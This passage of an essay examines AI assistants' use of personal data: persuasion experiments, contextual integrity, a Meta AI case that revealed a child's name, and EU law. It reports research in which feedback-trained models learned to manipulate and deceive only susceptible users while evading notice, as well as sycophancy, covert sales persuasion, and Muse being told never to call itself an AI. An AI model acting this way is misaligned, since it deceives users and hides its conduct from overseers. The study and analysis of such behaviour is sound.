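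If Dana asked about the quarrel with her sister, she might therefore be less likely to apologize and more likely to consult the assistant next time. The developer could not tell from her rating of the conversation that anything had gone wrong. However, people's stated intentions are weaker evidence than their actions, and the effect of a single conversation may fade quickly.

Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues linking longer exposure to lower satisfaction with human interaction. They also mention an experiment in which few participants adopted poorly justified moral advice, which suggests that people don't follow AI advice blindly.

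An assistant can have these effects without a user profile. In the five-day DeepMind trial, how close people felt to the assistant depended more on repeated use than on personalization. A profile could still make matters worse by making the assistant more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't.

### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

The best-known evidence that tailoring can make an AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated a political or social question for ten minutes against another person or GPT-4, with sides assigned at random. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 had instructions to use these facts to be more convincing.

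The outcome was how much participants agreed with their opponent's side after the debate, accounting for their earlier views. The table compares the odds of greater agreement with the odds in debates between two people who had no personal information about each other.

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
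| GPT-4 without personal information | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% figure compares personalized GPT-4 with a human opponent, so it combines the effect of the personal information with the effect of facing GPT-4. Researchers sometimes overlook this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data. To isolate the personal information, the two versions of GPT-4 have to be compared with each other:

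1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49

That is an increase of about 49%, which the original article reported as statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data are compatible with a large benefit from personal information or with none. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates.

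Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments. Almost 77,000 UK adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Models given a simple instruction to be persuasive moved opinion by an average of 8.34 points compared with a control group.

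The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial opinion and her explanation of it. The others used this information, along with nine demographic and political facts, to train the model or to choose between its possible replies. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any study.

Other changes had larger effects. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points. Using a second model, trained to predict which replies would change people's minds, added 2.32 points for open models. These methods also made the models' claims less accurate. If Dana is worried about being talked into something, a reply full of doubtful claims may be a bigger danger than one that mentions her marathon.

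### Why the results differ

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The corrected interval from the debates is wide enough to include a very small effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a small effect with far more participants.

The formats may also explain part of the gap. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, while the political conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for dozens of factual claims. Choosing an argument that suits the listener might matter more when there is time for only one, though neither experiment tested this.

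Studies also measure different outcomes, and a message can make a good impression without changing what someone does. Akbulut and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people found messages matched to their personality or politics more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently change donations.

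"Personalization" covers several techniques. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes between matching someone's personality, matching their communication style, and using facts such as their age or occupation. There is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect. Evidence on personalization by language models was thin until recently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalization.

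The accuracy of the tailoring matters as well. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Personalized messages raised more than generic ones in only one study, but messages personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no advantage from tailoring GPT-4's political messages to people's attributes. They suggested that GPT-4 might misjudge what particular groups believe, or that the best argument on an issue might be much the same for everyone. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stressed that studies with better models or methods might still find an effect.

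A small average effect can also conceal a large effect on a few people. If personalization moved 2% of people by 20 points and nobody else, the average would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. There is no evidence that their result arose this way, but because it could have, a small average is only limited reassurance for someone who is unusually easy to influence.

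Political debates are also a poor guide to Dana's loan. Her profile is useful to a lender mainly because it identifies her as someone who may need money badly enough to accept a high fee, not because it helps the lender find the right argument. The persuasion experiments also used facts and opinions that participants had supplied themselves. An assistant working from Dana's likes would make more mistakes, some of which would weaken its pitch.

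### Learning whom to manipulate

A model can learn to look for susceptible users without being instructed to. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that a system trained to win people's approval has an incentive to win it by any means that works, including manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by training language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation.

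The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. This makes the problem easy to miss, since a developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no susceptible users. Extra safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

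The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often it happens in real products. In a real case in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the existing restraints on sycophancy. The model had become more flattering in general, and there was no sign that it had singled out susceptible people.

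Evidence about real users' ratings is mixed. Ghosh and colleagues report a 2026 finding by Sharma and colleagues that users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked leading them towards false beliefs or actions at odds with their values. But the raters Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied only weakly preferred agreement.

A model in these conditions has to identify which users are susceptible. A user profile could make that easier by revealing, before Dana types anything, that she is worried about money or responds to late-night nudges.

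### Selling and engagement

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when a company tells an assistant to sell. Its 2,012 participants, who often read e-books, each chose one from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

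| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Noticed any bias and correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

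The last column shows the average accuracy score, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero. Results were similar across five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Putting sponsored books first in a chat had little effect on what people chose, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the sponsored books' share. An openly labeled sales pitch worked almost as well as an unlabeled one, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is a problem for the view that manipulation has to be hidden, though its defenders could answer that many people failed to recognize the influence with or without labels.

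After the experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, but most people who had wanted their book still did. A book is a low-stakes purchase, though, and people might react differently if the sponsored product were a loan.

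This experiment suggests that instructing a chatbot to sell is dangerous enough even without personal data. It doesn't measure the effect of such data, because Salvi and colleagues didn't vary what the chatbots knew about participants.

Assistants can also support advertising indirectly. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* that when Meta announced it would use conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements, people could opt out only by not using the assistant. The linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that the obvious next worry was a chatbot nudging people to reveal things that would make them easier to target. She also thought the change would add to Meta's financial incentive to keep people chatting. Meta replied that it was focused on building a good product and that advertisements would not appear inside the conversations.

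Bender was describing an incentive, which doesn't establish that Meta's assistant behaves this way. But if it did, a user would have trouble detecting it. If the assistant asked Dana how she was coping with her bills, the question might be a sensible part of its advice, and her answer could also be useful to an advertiser.

### Adapting to an audience

One reply to all these worries is that good communication always adapts to its audience. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) observes that people act differently with friends, with family and at the office. A debt adviser who spoke to a frightened client exactly as she spoke to a banker would be bad at her job. An assistant that could never take Dana's circumstances into account would be less helpful to her.

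Some influence is unavoidable, because the fee has to appear somewhere in the answer and its position will affect how likely Dana is to notice it. But that doesn't justify putting it where a worried borrower is most likely to overlook it. In reply to a similar defence of nudges, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

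The reply is convincing about vocabulary, examples and level of detail, but weaker when adapting an answer makes it harder for Dana to judge her options. A debt adviser and a loan salesman might both notice that she is anxious and change what they say because of it, but only the adviser would be doing so to help her understand the loan.

Dana also knows roughly what a human adviser has seen and heard, so she can correct a wrong impression, but she doesn't know what an assistant has read about her. If it told her it had opened with a warning because she had liked posts from a debt-advice charity, she could explain that a friend works there and ask for the plain answer. Explaining the sales pitch in the same way would probably put her off the loan, although the experiment with the books suggests some people would take it anyway.

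## Whether posting in public counts as permission

Dana posted about her races on an open account, and nobody made her do it. Many people would say that this settles the question, because an assistant that reads her posts learns nothing a stranger couldn't. Their argument has four steps:

1. Dana published her posts, likes and follows.
2. Anyone may read what she published.
3. So her assistant may read it.
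4. So her assistant may use it when it answers her.

### Reading, combining, inferring and acting

The first step applies better to her posts than to her list of followed accounts. She wrote the posts for other people to read, but she followed a gun-rights account to see what it published, and the platform showed everyone else that she followed it.

The second step is hard to dispute. A neighbour who reads Dana's public account does nothing wrong, and public discussion would be impossible if people needed permission to read what others publish.

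The third step treats software that collects everything as one more reader. Nissenbaum (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that one party recording the contents of your shopping cart affects your privacy in a way that ten people each seeing them on a different day does not. She also retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison about how combining facts can reveal a new one. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. Another guest then greets the priest warmly and says that he was the first person to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can infer that this guest committed the murder, though neither remark reveals it alone.

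The fourth step covers both inferring and acting. People draw conclusions about each other all the time, and a friend who sees Dana's likes and wonders whether she is short of money hasn't wronged her. According to Nissenbaum, companies that analyse personal data defend themselves similarly, by claiming a right to think and reason about what they hold. But the friend would wrong Dana by passing the guess on to her landlord. Friends also don't act on most of their guesses, whereas an assistant with a user profile may store the guess and read it again before every answer, so it is nearly always in a position to act on it.

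Permission to read a public post therefore doesn't settle whether other uses of it are acceptable, so we need another way to decide which ones are.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, proposed the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. The theory builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of social life have their own standards of justice. She argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that surveillance in public can violate a right to privacy.

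Privacy in this sense means that information goes where it should, not that it stays secret. Patients can tell doctors their symptoms, and tenants can show landlords their finances, without giving up any privacy. But a doctor who told a patient's employer about those symptoms would violate the patient's privacy.

A full description of an information flow specifies five parameters. One of them, the transmission principle, is the condition under which information passes from one party to another, such as in confidence, by sale, under a warrant or with the subject's consent. Consent is therefore only one possible value of one parameter. The table compares the flow when another user looks at Dana's follows with the flow when her assistant receives them.

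| Parameter | Another user looks at her account | The follows reach her assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dana | Dana |
| Sender | Dana, through her account | The platform or a search tool |
| Recipient | Followers and curious visitors | The assistant and the company that runs it |
| Type of information | A list of accounts | The same list, or a conclusion such as "supports gun rights" |
| Transmission principle | Someone decides to visit an open account | Software passes the data on automatically |

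The recipient and the transmission principle change in every version of the process, and the sender usually changes too. The type of information changes only if a system infers something. Nissenbaum uses the same kind of comparison to answer people who defend street cameras by saying that passers-by can see you anyway. Her answer is that you can't see who is watching through a camera the way you can see a passer-by looking at you.

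The change in the type of information matters most for inferred traits. Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold raw data doesn't extend to whatever can be derived from it, though companies tend to assume it does. Suppose the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only if she posts it. Facebook would then breach the norm by inferring it from her network of friends, even though she shared the network willingly.

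Many people have the opposite instinct to the companies. When they hear that the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from their shopping, they feel that the strict norms about pregnancy should also cover the purchases that revealed it. Nissenbaum doesn't adopt this as a general rule either. She thinks we should judge each new flow of information on its merits, and that whether an inference is valid has no bearing on whether anyone should make it. She draws a comparison with a fertilizer bomb, which nobody would defend on the grounds that farmers use the ingredients. But the US government later proposed making people register to buy large amounts of one ingredient, ammonium nitrate, so a dangerous product can sometimes justify limits on its harmless parts. A ban on using Dana's likes of a debt-advice charity would be a similar limit.

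The five parameters also don't cover how the recipient uses the information. An assistant could get the list of accounts Dana follows from the same platform, on the same conditions, whether she is asking about a marathon or a gun law. Anupam Datta, who helped Nissenbaum formalize the theory, has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded. The case for adding it seems strong for assistants, because most of the disagreement is about use.

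### When a new flow is better than the old norm

An information flow that departs from established norms is suspect, but it may still be acceptable. Nissenbaum presumes that existing norms reflect a settled compromise between different interests, so she favors them at first. A new practice can overcome that presumption in the second stage of the analysis, which compares the old and new flows in terms of the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as freedom and fairness, and the purposes of the setting.

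Her example for the last of these is medicine. Patients who fear that their information will leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. So confidentiality serves the purpose of medicine as well as the patient. The same reasoning can justify sharing information against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

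Dana's three questions come out differently under this test.

Using her post about her last race is easiest to justify when the assistant is writing her training plan. She gets a better plan if it takes account of the race, and nobody obviously loses. Ignoring the race because she mentioned it on X would protect her from very little, although she could also just tell the assistant about it.

When a user asks what happened after a gun law passed, an answer that depends on which accounts she follows defeats the purpose of asking. Tailoring answers this way could also lead people to stop following accounts they disagree with or are merely curious about, if they expect the accounts they follow to influence every political answer they get.

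The loan is a harder case. A firmer warning might help Dana, which is a reason to use the inference. But a debt-advice charity can help only people willing to approach it. If liking its posts could lead every assistant a person uses to record her as poor, some people might avoid the charity, much as patients would avoid a doctor who gossips. That would count against the practice even if Dana got better advice. How many people would react this way is an empirical question, and the number may be small.

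### What Meta AI told one mother

The argument from public data assumes that the person published the information herself. A case from September 2026 shows that this assumption can easily be false.

Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports that Kalie Robins, a mother of two in Utah, posted an Instagram video of herself and one of her young daughters singing in the car. The girl's face was visible, but Robins didn't name her and told Dupré that none of her other posts on the account had named her children. The video also appeared on Facebook, and when Robins went back to it there, Meta AI was suggesting the question "Who's the child passenger?"

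She tapped on it to see what would happen. Meta AI named the girl in the video and then her sister, apparently by combining Robins's page with years of posts on Meta's platforms, mostly by relatives such as grandparents. It then suggested more questions, such as one about the daughters' ages. It answered that one with a timeline assembled from birthday posts and birth announcements, including a photograph of a newborn shared by the child's grandmother. In a later video, Robins said that Meta AI had also shown a message about "pinpointing" her location.

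Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026) reported in October that Meta said it had "missed the mark" and had fixed the issue that prompted the questions. Marketplace calls the chatbot Muse, but Meta AI seems more likely. Dupré describes the Meta AI feature built into Facebook, and she dates the video to the week before her 10 September article, while Muse launched on 8 September.

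Robins had been careful about her daughters' names, but it made no difference. What is public about a person includes what other people post about her, and she may not know about all of it. Dana might never mention money online, but her sister could joke in public about the cash Dana owes her.

Almost every parameter changed in this case. A grandmother had told her friends and family about a birth. Meta AI used that announcement and others like it to give a child's name and age in answer to a question it had itself suggested. The information was about young children, who hadn't agreed to any of this.

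The screenshots came from Robins, the girls' mother, so they don't show whether Meta AI would have told other viewers the same things. If it would have, a stranger could have learned the name and age of a child in a car. The question was an odd one to suggest to a mother, who already knew the answer, so the software may have generated it from the video regardless of who was watching. It is also unclear how many of the relatives' posts were public. If the grandmother had shared hers only with friends, the argument from public data wouldn't apply.

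Meta's fix also applied only to suggested questions, so its assistant may still answer the same questions when somebody types them in.

Under the second stage of Nissenbaum's analysis, a complete ban on combining relatives' posts would go too far. If Robins had asked Meta AI to collect her daughters' birthday photographs for an album, it might have searched many of the same posts, and she would probably have been pleased. The children's mother would have made the request for her own purpose, and the family would have received the result.

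### What friends tell an assistant

Muse collects information about other people more systematically. TIME found that Muse's pages on a user's contacts record how they met, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. A user can agree to this for herself, but not for the people she talks about.

Requiring an assistant to get other people's consent every time its user mentions them would be unreasonable. People discuss their friends with other friends, therapists and sometimes secretaries, and an assistant that refused to discuss anyone else couldn't help its user plan a birthday dinner. The main difference is that an assistant may keep a record. If a user mentions Dana's quarrel with her sister, a friend may forget it by the weekend, but Muse may keep it on a page about Dana.

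Leibo and colleagues distinguish the general norms that govern how we treat strangers, which nobody can change alone, from what is appropriate between friends, which depends on the history of the particular friendship. Dana may be happy for an old friend to talk about her because she knows what that friend will repeat and to whom. She has no such history with her friend's assistant. A reasonable compromise might let the assistant use what it hears about Dana for the current task, but not build a lasting file on her or infer traits that her friend never mentioned.

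### Consent to what nobody can foresee

If publishing something isn't permission to draw conclusions from it, a company could ask for permission directly. Whether it really gets permission depends largely on the default. If the setting starts switched on, the company treats Dana's silence as agreement, although she may never have opened the menu and the company can't tell whether she has. When Muse asks for access to her email, Dana at least has to do something to grant it.

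An informed choice is harder to obtain. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer privacy policies can't fix notice and consent, because it depends on people being able to understand everything relevant to a choice when they make it. But participants in the study by Wang, Taft and colleagues were only slightly better than chance at identifying which trait a model could infer from a comment. Even an honest notice couldn't list the conclusions that a future model will draw from Dana's posts, and some of her likes may be older than the assistant that now reads them.

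The problem is worse for data that means almost nothing by itself, such as a click or the number of seconds someone spends on a video. Nissenbaum writes that relying on consent for data like this "makes a mockery of choice", because people can't make a choice without understanding what they are agreeing to.

Dana's refusal may also protect her less than she expects. Even if she keeps her own data out of the training, a company can learn from other users that people who like certain pages tend to be short of money, then apply that pattern to her.

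A patient can validly consent to an operation without knowing much anatomy, but professional and legal rules already forbid the surgeon to do most of what the patient would object to, so consent has to settle only a few remaining questions. Nissenbaum proposes similar limits for the internet, with norms for each setting governing what information a website may collect, whom it may share it with and on what conditions. Consent could work much better within such limits. Dana can understand "use my posts about races to plan my training" better than "use my activity to improve my experience", because the first names both the information and the use.

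Consent also means less when refusing is hard. The settings described earlier are mostly all-or-nothing, so Dana can't prevent guesses about her money without also giving up a training plan that accounts for her races. Robins's daughters never had a chance to refuse, and Robins herself, according to Marketplace, has rethought what and how she posts, even though the problem came largely from other people's posts.

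### An assistant that works for the user

The best reply to these worries is that Dana's assistant uses information about her to answer her, unlike a stranger compiling a file on her. If nobody else sees the answer, the information has in a sense only returned to her, and it may seem strange to call that a violation of her privacy. People expect a good personal secretary to remember what they like and to notice when they are under strain.

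In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient's role matters. Sending symptoms to a doctor is acceptable because the word "doctor" implies training, a function and obligations, which "Person A" does not. So the reply is convincing to the extent that an assistant has comparable obligations. Calli Schroeder disputes that it does, writing in EPIC's *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the term "AI agent" can wrongly suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest, which she says is far from today's reality.

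Muse's instructions partly support both sides. Much of what TIME found is what a devoted secretary might do, such as keeping track of shared interests. But Meta also tells Muse to strengthen its relationship with the user by noticing inside jokes and memorable phrases, and never to call itself an AI in voice mode. The user may enjoy a closer relationship, but it also benefits Meta, which wants her to keep using the product and connect more of her accounts.

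A company could make the reply much stronger by accepting a secretary's duties. It would use what the assistant knows only for the user's purposes, keep it from the rest of the business, and tell the user what the assistant has concluded when she asks. Even then, the reply would cover only the user's own information. It would justify using Dana's races to write her training plan, but it would not justify telling a stranger who the child in the car is.

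Another common answer is to give users visible controls. These would help if they showed Dana the inferred traits and let her decide which questions each one could affect. She could then read "financially stretched" instead of having to predict that conclusion, which would solve much of the problem of foresight. Controls are much less useful to people who don't use the product. Robins, for example, had no setting that governed what her daughters' grandmother had posted.

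### Vague norms and who defines them

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis argues that courts applying the theory of contextual integrity would end up favouring companies that collect data. His first complaint is that the theory is too indeterminate, because its second stage requires a judge to weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values but does not rank them. He cites the sociologist James Rule, who similarly doubts that careful analysts given the same facts would reach the same conclusion.

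People can also disagree about what the setting is. Nissenbaum treats people searching on Google as researchers in something like a library, while Diamantis expects Google to describe them as consumers of its services, or even as a product for its advertisers. Each description brings different norms. X could say that Dana is a customer of a personalized service, where it is normal to use the list of accounts she follows, while Dana might say that she was chatting with other runners.

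Diamantis's second objection is that companies can change the norms used to judge them. A company that loses a case can change the practice slightly and try again. If it wins, the practice continues, people get used to it, and it becomes one of the norms by which judges assess the next case. This seems a serious danger with assistants, because if most people come to expect that their likes will shape the answers they get, a theory based on expectations will give fewer and fewer grounds for objecting. Such a theory can then be too strict about useful new practices and too lenient about harmful old ones.

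Nissenbaum has partial answers to both complaints. She cites two large studies in which people judged short descriptions of information flows, and their judgments depended on all five parameters in fairly refined ways. People also had strong expectations about some information in public records, such as whether a person had voted. Leibo and colleagues point out that norms can be real even when nobody can state them precisely, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Nissenbaum concedes that familiar practices may reflect the interests of the powerful, but hopes that the second stage will expose this. She also accepts that some new technologies may have no established norm to start from, in which case the analyst can go straight to interests, values and purposes.

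It still matters who carries out the analysis. Diamantis writes about neutral judges who hear both sides. A company deciding what its own assistant may infer would hear only one side, and would also choose how to describe the setting. He doesn't claim that any rival theory is better. A rule based on consent or on what is public would be simpler, but mainly because it ignores most of the differences between Dana's three questions.

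Diamantis notes that computer scientists tend to stop after identifying the setting and its norms, without using the theory to evaluate whether a flow of information is justified. He cites a 2017 survey by Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum, in which none of the computer science papers based its technical work on the evaluative part of the theory. The survey predates today's language models, but anyone testing them would be tempted to take the same shortcut, because asking people whether they expect a flow is much easier than working out whether it is justified.

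A language model trained to match those expectations could be too cautious in some cases and too permissive in others. It might refuse to use Dana's race history because people are not yet used to assistants reading their posts, but readily use her purchases because people have put up with targeted advertising for years.

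## What the law says about inferred traits

European law treats an inference about a person as information about that person, even if the inference is wrong. Its rules are strict for inferences about politics or health and much looser for inferences about money. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and most state privacy laws exempt information that people have made public.

### Profiling and special-category data

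The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identifiable person and has no general exemption for public information. If Dana lived in Vienna, the list of accounts she follows and the words "financially stretched" in her user profile would both be personal data.

Under the GDPR, profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data, for instance to predict their economic situation, health or interests. A company may do this if it has one of the regulation's legal grounds, such as the user's consent, a contract it can't perform without the profiling, or a "legitimate interest" that the user's own interests don't override. The user can object to profiling based on a legitimate interest.

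A stricter rule applies when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. It would probably cover an automatic loan refusal, but probably not an assistant's advice about a loan, because Dana still makes the decision.

Special-category data get the most protection. They include data revealing political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or union membership, and data concerning health or sexual orientation. Income and debt are not included. Companies may not process special-category data unless an exception applies. The two exceptions most relevant to assistants are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public".

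### A partner's name

Three judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, explain how these rules apply to inferences.

The CJEU case *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), known as OT, came from Lithuania, where heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A declaration could name the person's spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such information counts as processing special-category data.

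The GDPR refers to data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" sexual orientation. The judges accepted that "revealing" naturally covers facts a reader has to deduce, while "concerning" suggests a more direct link. They gave both words the wider meaning anyway, because a narrow reading would have weakened the GDPR's protection.

The Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions, but the final ruling mentions only sexual orientation. Political opinions look like the easier case, since the regulation itself refers to data "revealing" them.

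*A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks where this reasoning stops. A model can infer someone's politics if they follow a country singer and a fishing magazine, so on a literal reading almost any list of followed social media accounts would be special-category data. Before all three judgments, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, took a narrower view in its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users. It said that holding data from which a platform could infer a sensitive trait doesn't trigger the ban if the platform doesn't make the inference and has taken steps to prevent it.

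### When a like is "manifestly made public"

The second judgment, which the EU's fundamental rights agency publishes as *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), arose from a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt. Meta had been linking people's Facebook accounts to data about their visits to other websites and their use of other Meta services.

The CJEU held that visiting a website doesn't make the visit public. Tapping a "Like" or "Share" button there makes the resulting data public only if the user has clearly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to show it to an unlimited number of people. If there are settings for this, the user's choice of settings can be enough to establish that.

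The exception also covers only what a person publishes about herself. If Dana's sister posts that Dana is depressed, an assistant can't treat Dana's health as something Dana has made public.

The judges added that the ban on processing special-category data applies even if the information is wrong or the company was not looking for it. So if Dana follows gun-rights accounts only because she reports on them for a newspaper, labeling her a supporter would still fall under the ban.

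The judgment also narrows the other legal grounds. The judges doubted that personalized content is necessary for a social network's contract with its users, because the network could offer an equivalent service without it. The same argument could work against assistants. X lets people turn off Grok's personalization, which suggests that Grok can answer questions without it. A company selling an agent like Muse would have a stronger case, since knowing the user is much of what it offers, but it would still have to show that the processing is indispensable and not just useful.

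### What one public statement allows

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EUCJ judgement*, the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems received advertisements aimed at gay men even though he had never stated his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile. He later mentioned his orientation at a public panel discussion.

The CJEU's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) held that Schrems's public statement about his sexual orientation didn't allow Meta to collect other data about it from outside websites and apps and analyse them to personalize advertisements. An adviser to the court had reached a similar result in the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-446/21* (2024), which concluded that the statement made his orientation "manifestly public" but that this didn't permit its use for personalized advertising.

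The judgment also limits the use of ordinary data. Companies may process only what is necessary for their purpose, and the judges held that this rules out using all of a person's data for targeted advertising with no time limit and no distinction between types of data. An assistant has a different purpose, so more of Dana's history may be necessary. Her training plan might need the race she ran last month, but it would be hard to argue that it also needs the charity's post she liked nine years ago.

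### Dana's politics under European law

None of the three cases involved an assistant, so applying them to assistants takes some guesswork. If a company's software concludes from the accounts Dana follows that she supports gun rights, the company has probably processed data revealing a political opinion and would need a legal exception to do so.

The company's best argument would be that Dana's list of follows is public and that she could have restricted her account. Dana could answer that she never chose to publish the list and only left a default setting unchanged. She could also say that she made public a list of accounts, not a political opinion. The second answer seems stronger the more follows the company had to combine to reach its conclusion. If she had posted "I support gun rights" on an open account, the company could probably use that post, but the Schrems judgment suggests that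 it couldn't rely on the post to justify searching her purchases for more evidence.

Explicit consent would be a safer basis. Under the GDPR, silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, so a personalization setting that is on by default wouldn't be enough.

The table shows how the same reasoning would probably apply to other parts of Dana's footprint.

| What the assistant uses | Type of data | What the company would probably need |
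|---|---|---|
| Her post about last month's race | Ordinary | A legitimate interest, with a right to object |
| Her post about a knee injury | Health | Consent, or proof that she clearly chose to publish it |
| Her follows, used to infer her politics | Political opinion | Explicit consent; the "public" exception is doubtful |
| Her likes, used to infer money troubles | Ordinary | A legitimate interest that outweighs hers |
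| A friend's message about her depression | Health | Dana's consent, or another exception |

The law gives Dana's debts, in the fourth row, less protection than her views on guns, though she may care more about hiding the debts. She could still argue that nobody who likes a charity's post expects an assistant to draw conclusions from it, and courts consider reasonable expectations when weighing the company's interests against hers.

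### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems directly. Since February 2025 it has banned two practices that bear on tailored answers.

The first ban, in Article 5(1)(a), covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

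Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a deceptive technique, but it too requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. Under both bans, the distortion can be either the aim or the effect, so a company can't avoid liability just by showing that it didn't intend the distortion. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

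The sales pitch for Dana's $400 loan might break the second ban, but the thresholds are high. A single $60 fee is probably not significant harm. If she extended the loan every two weeks for a year, she would pay 26 fees, or $1,560, and still owe the original $400, which looks much more serious. It is also unclear whether being short of money counts as a "specific economic situation", since the act's preamble gives extreme poverty as its example. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans, which don't bind courts, describe a similar case in which an algorithm aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in desperate financial need.

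Ordinary flattery or a slanted summary of research on gun laws would rarely meet these thresholds. Dana might end up misinformed, but a court would struggle to identify a particular decision that harmed her.

The EU amended the AI Act this summer. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the amendments keep the law's main provisions and add a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the member states gave final approval in late June.

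### Feeds and advertisements

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data. Unlike the GDPR, it makes no exception for users who consent. Meta's promise not to use chats about politics, health or religion for advertising covers almost the same categories, which may be why it doesn't include debt.

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling, as Bekavac and Mayer explain. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections and fundamental rights.

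These rules fit assistants poorly. Meta AI resembles a recommender system when it suggests reels to Dana inside Facebook, but it is less clearly recommending anything when it writes three paragraphs about a gun law. The requirement to assess risks is broader and could cover an assistant built into a large platform.

### Enforcement and reform in late 2026

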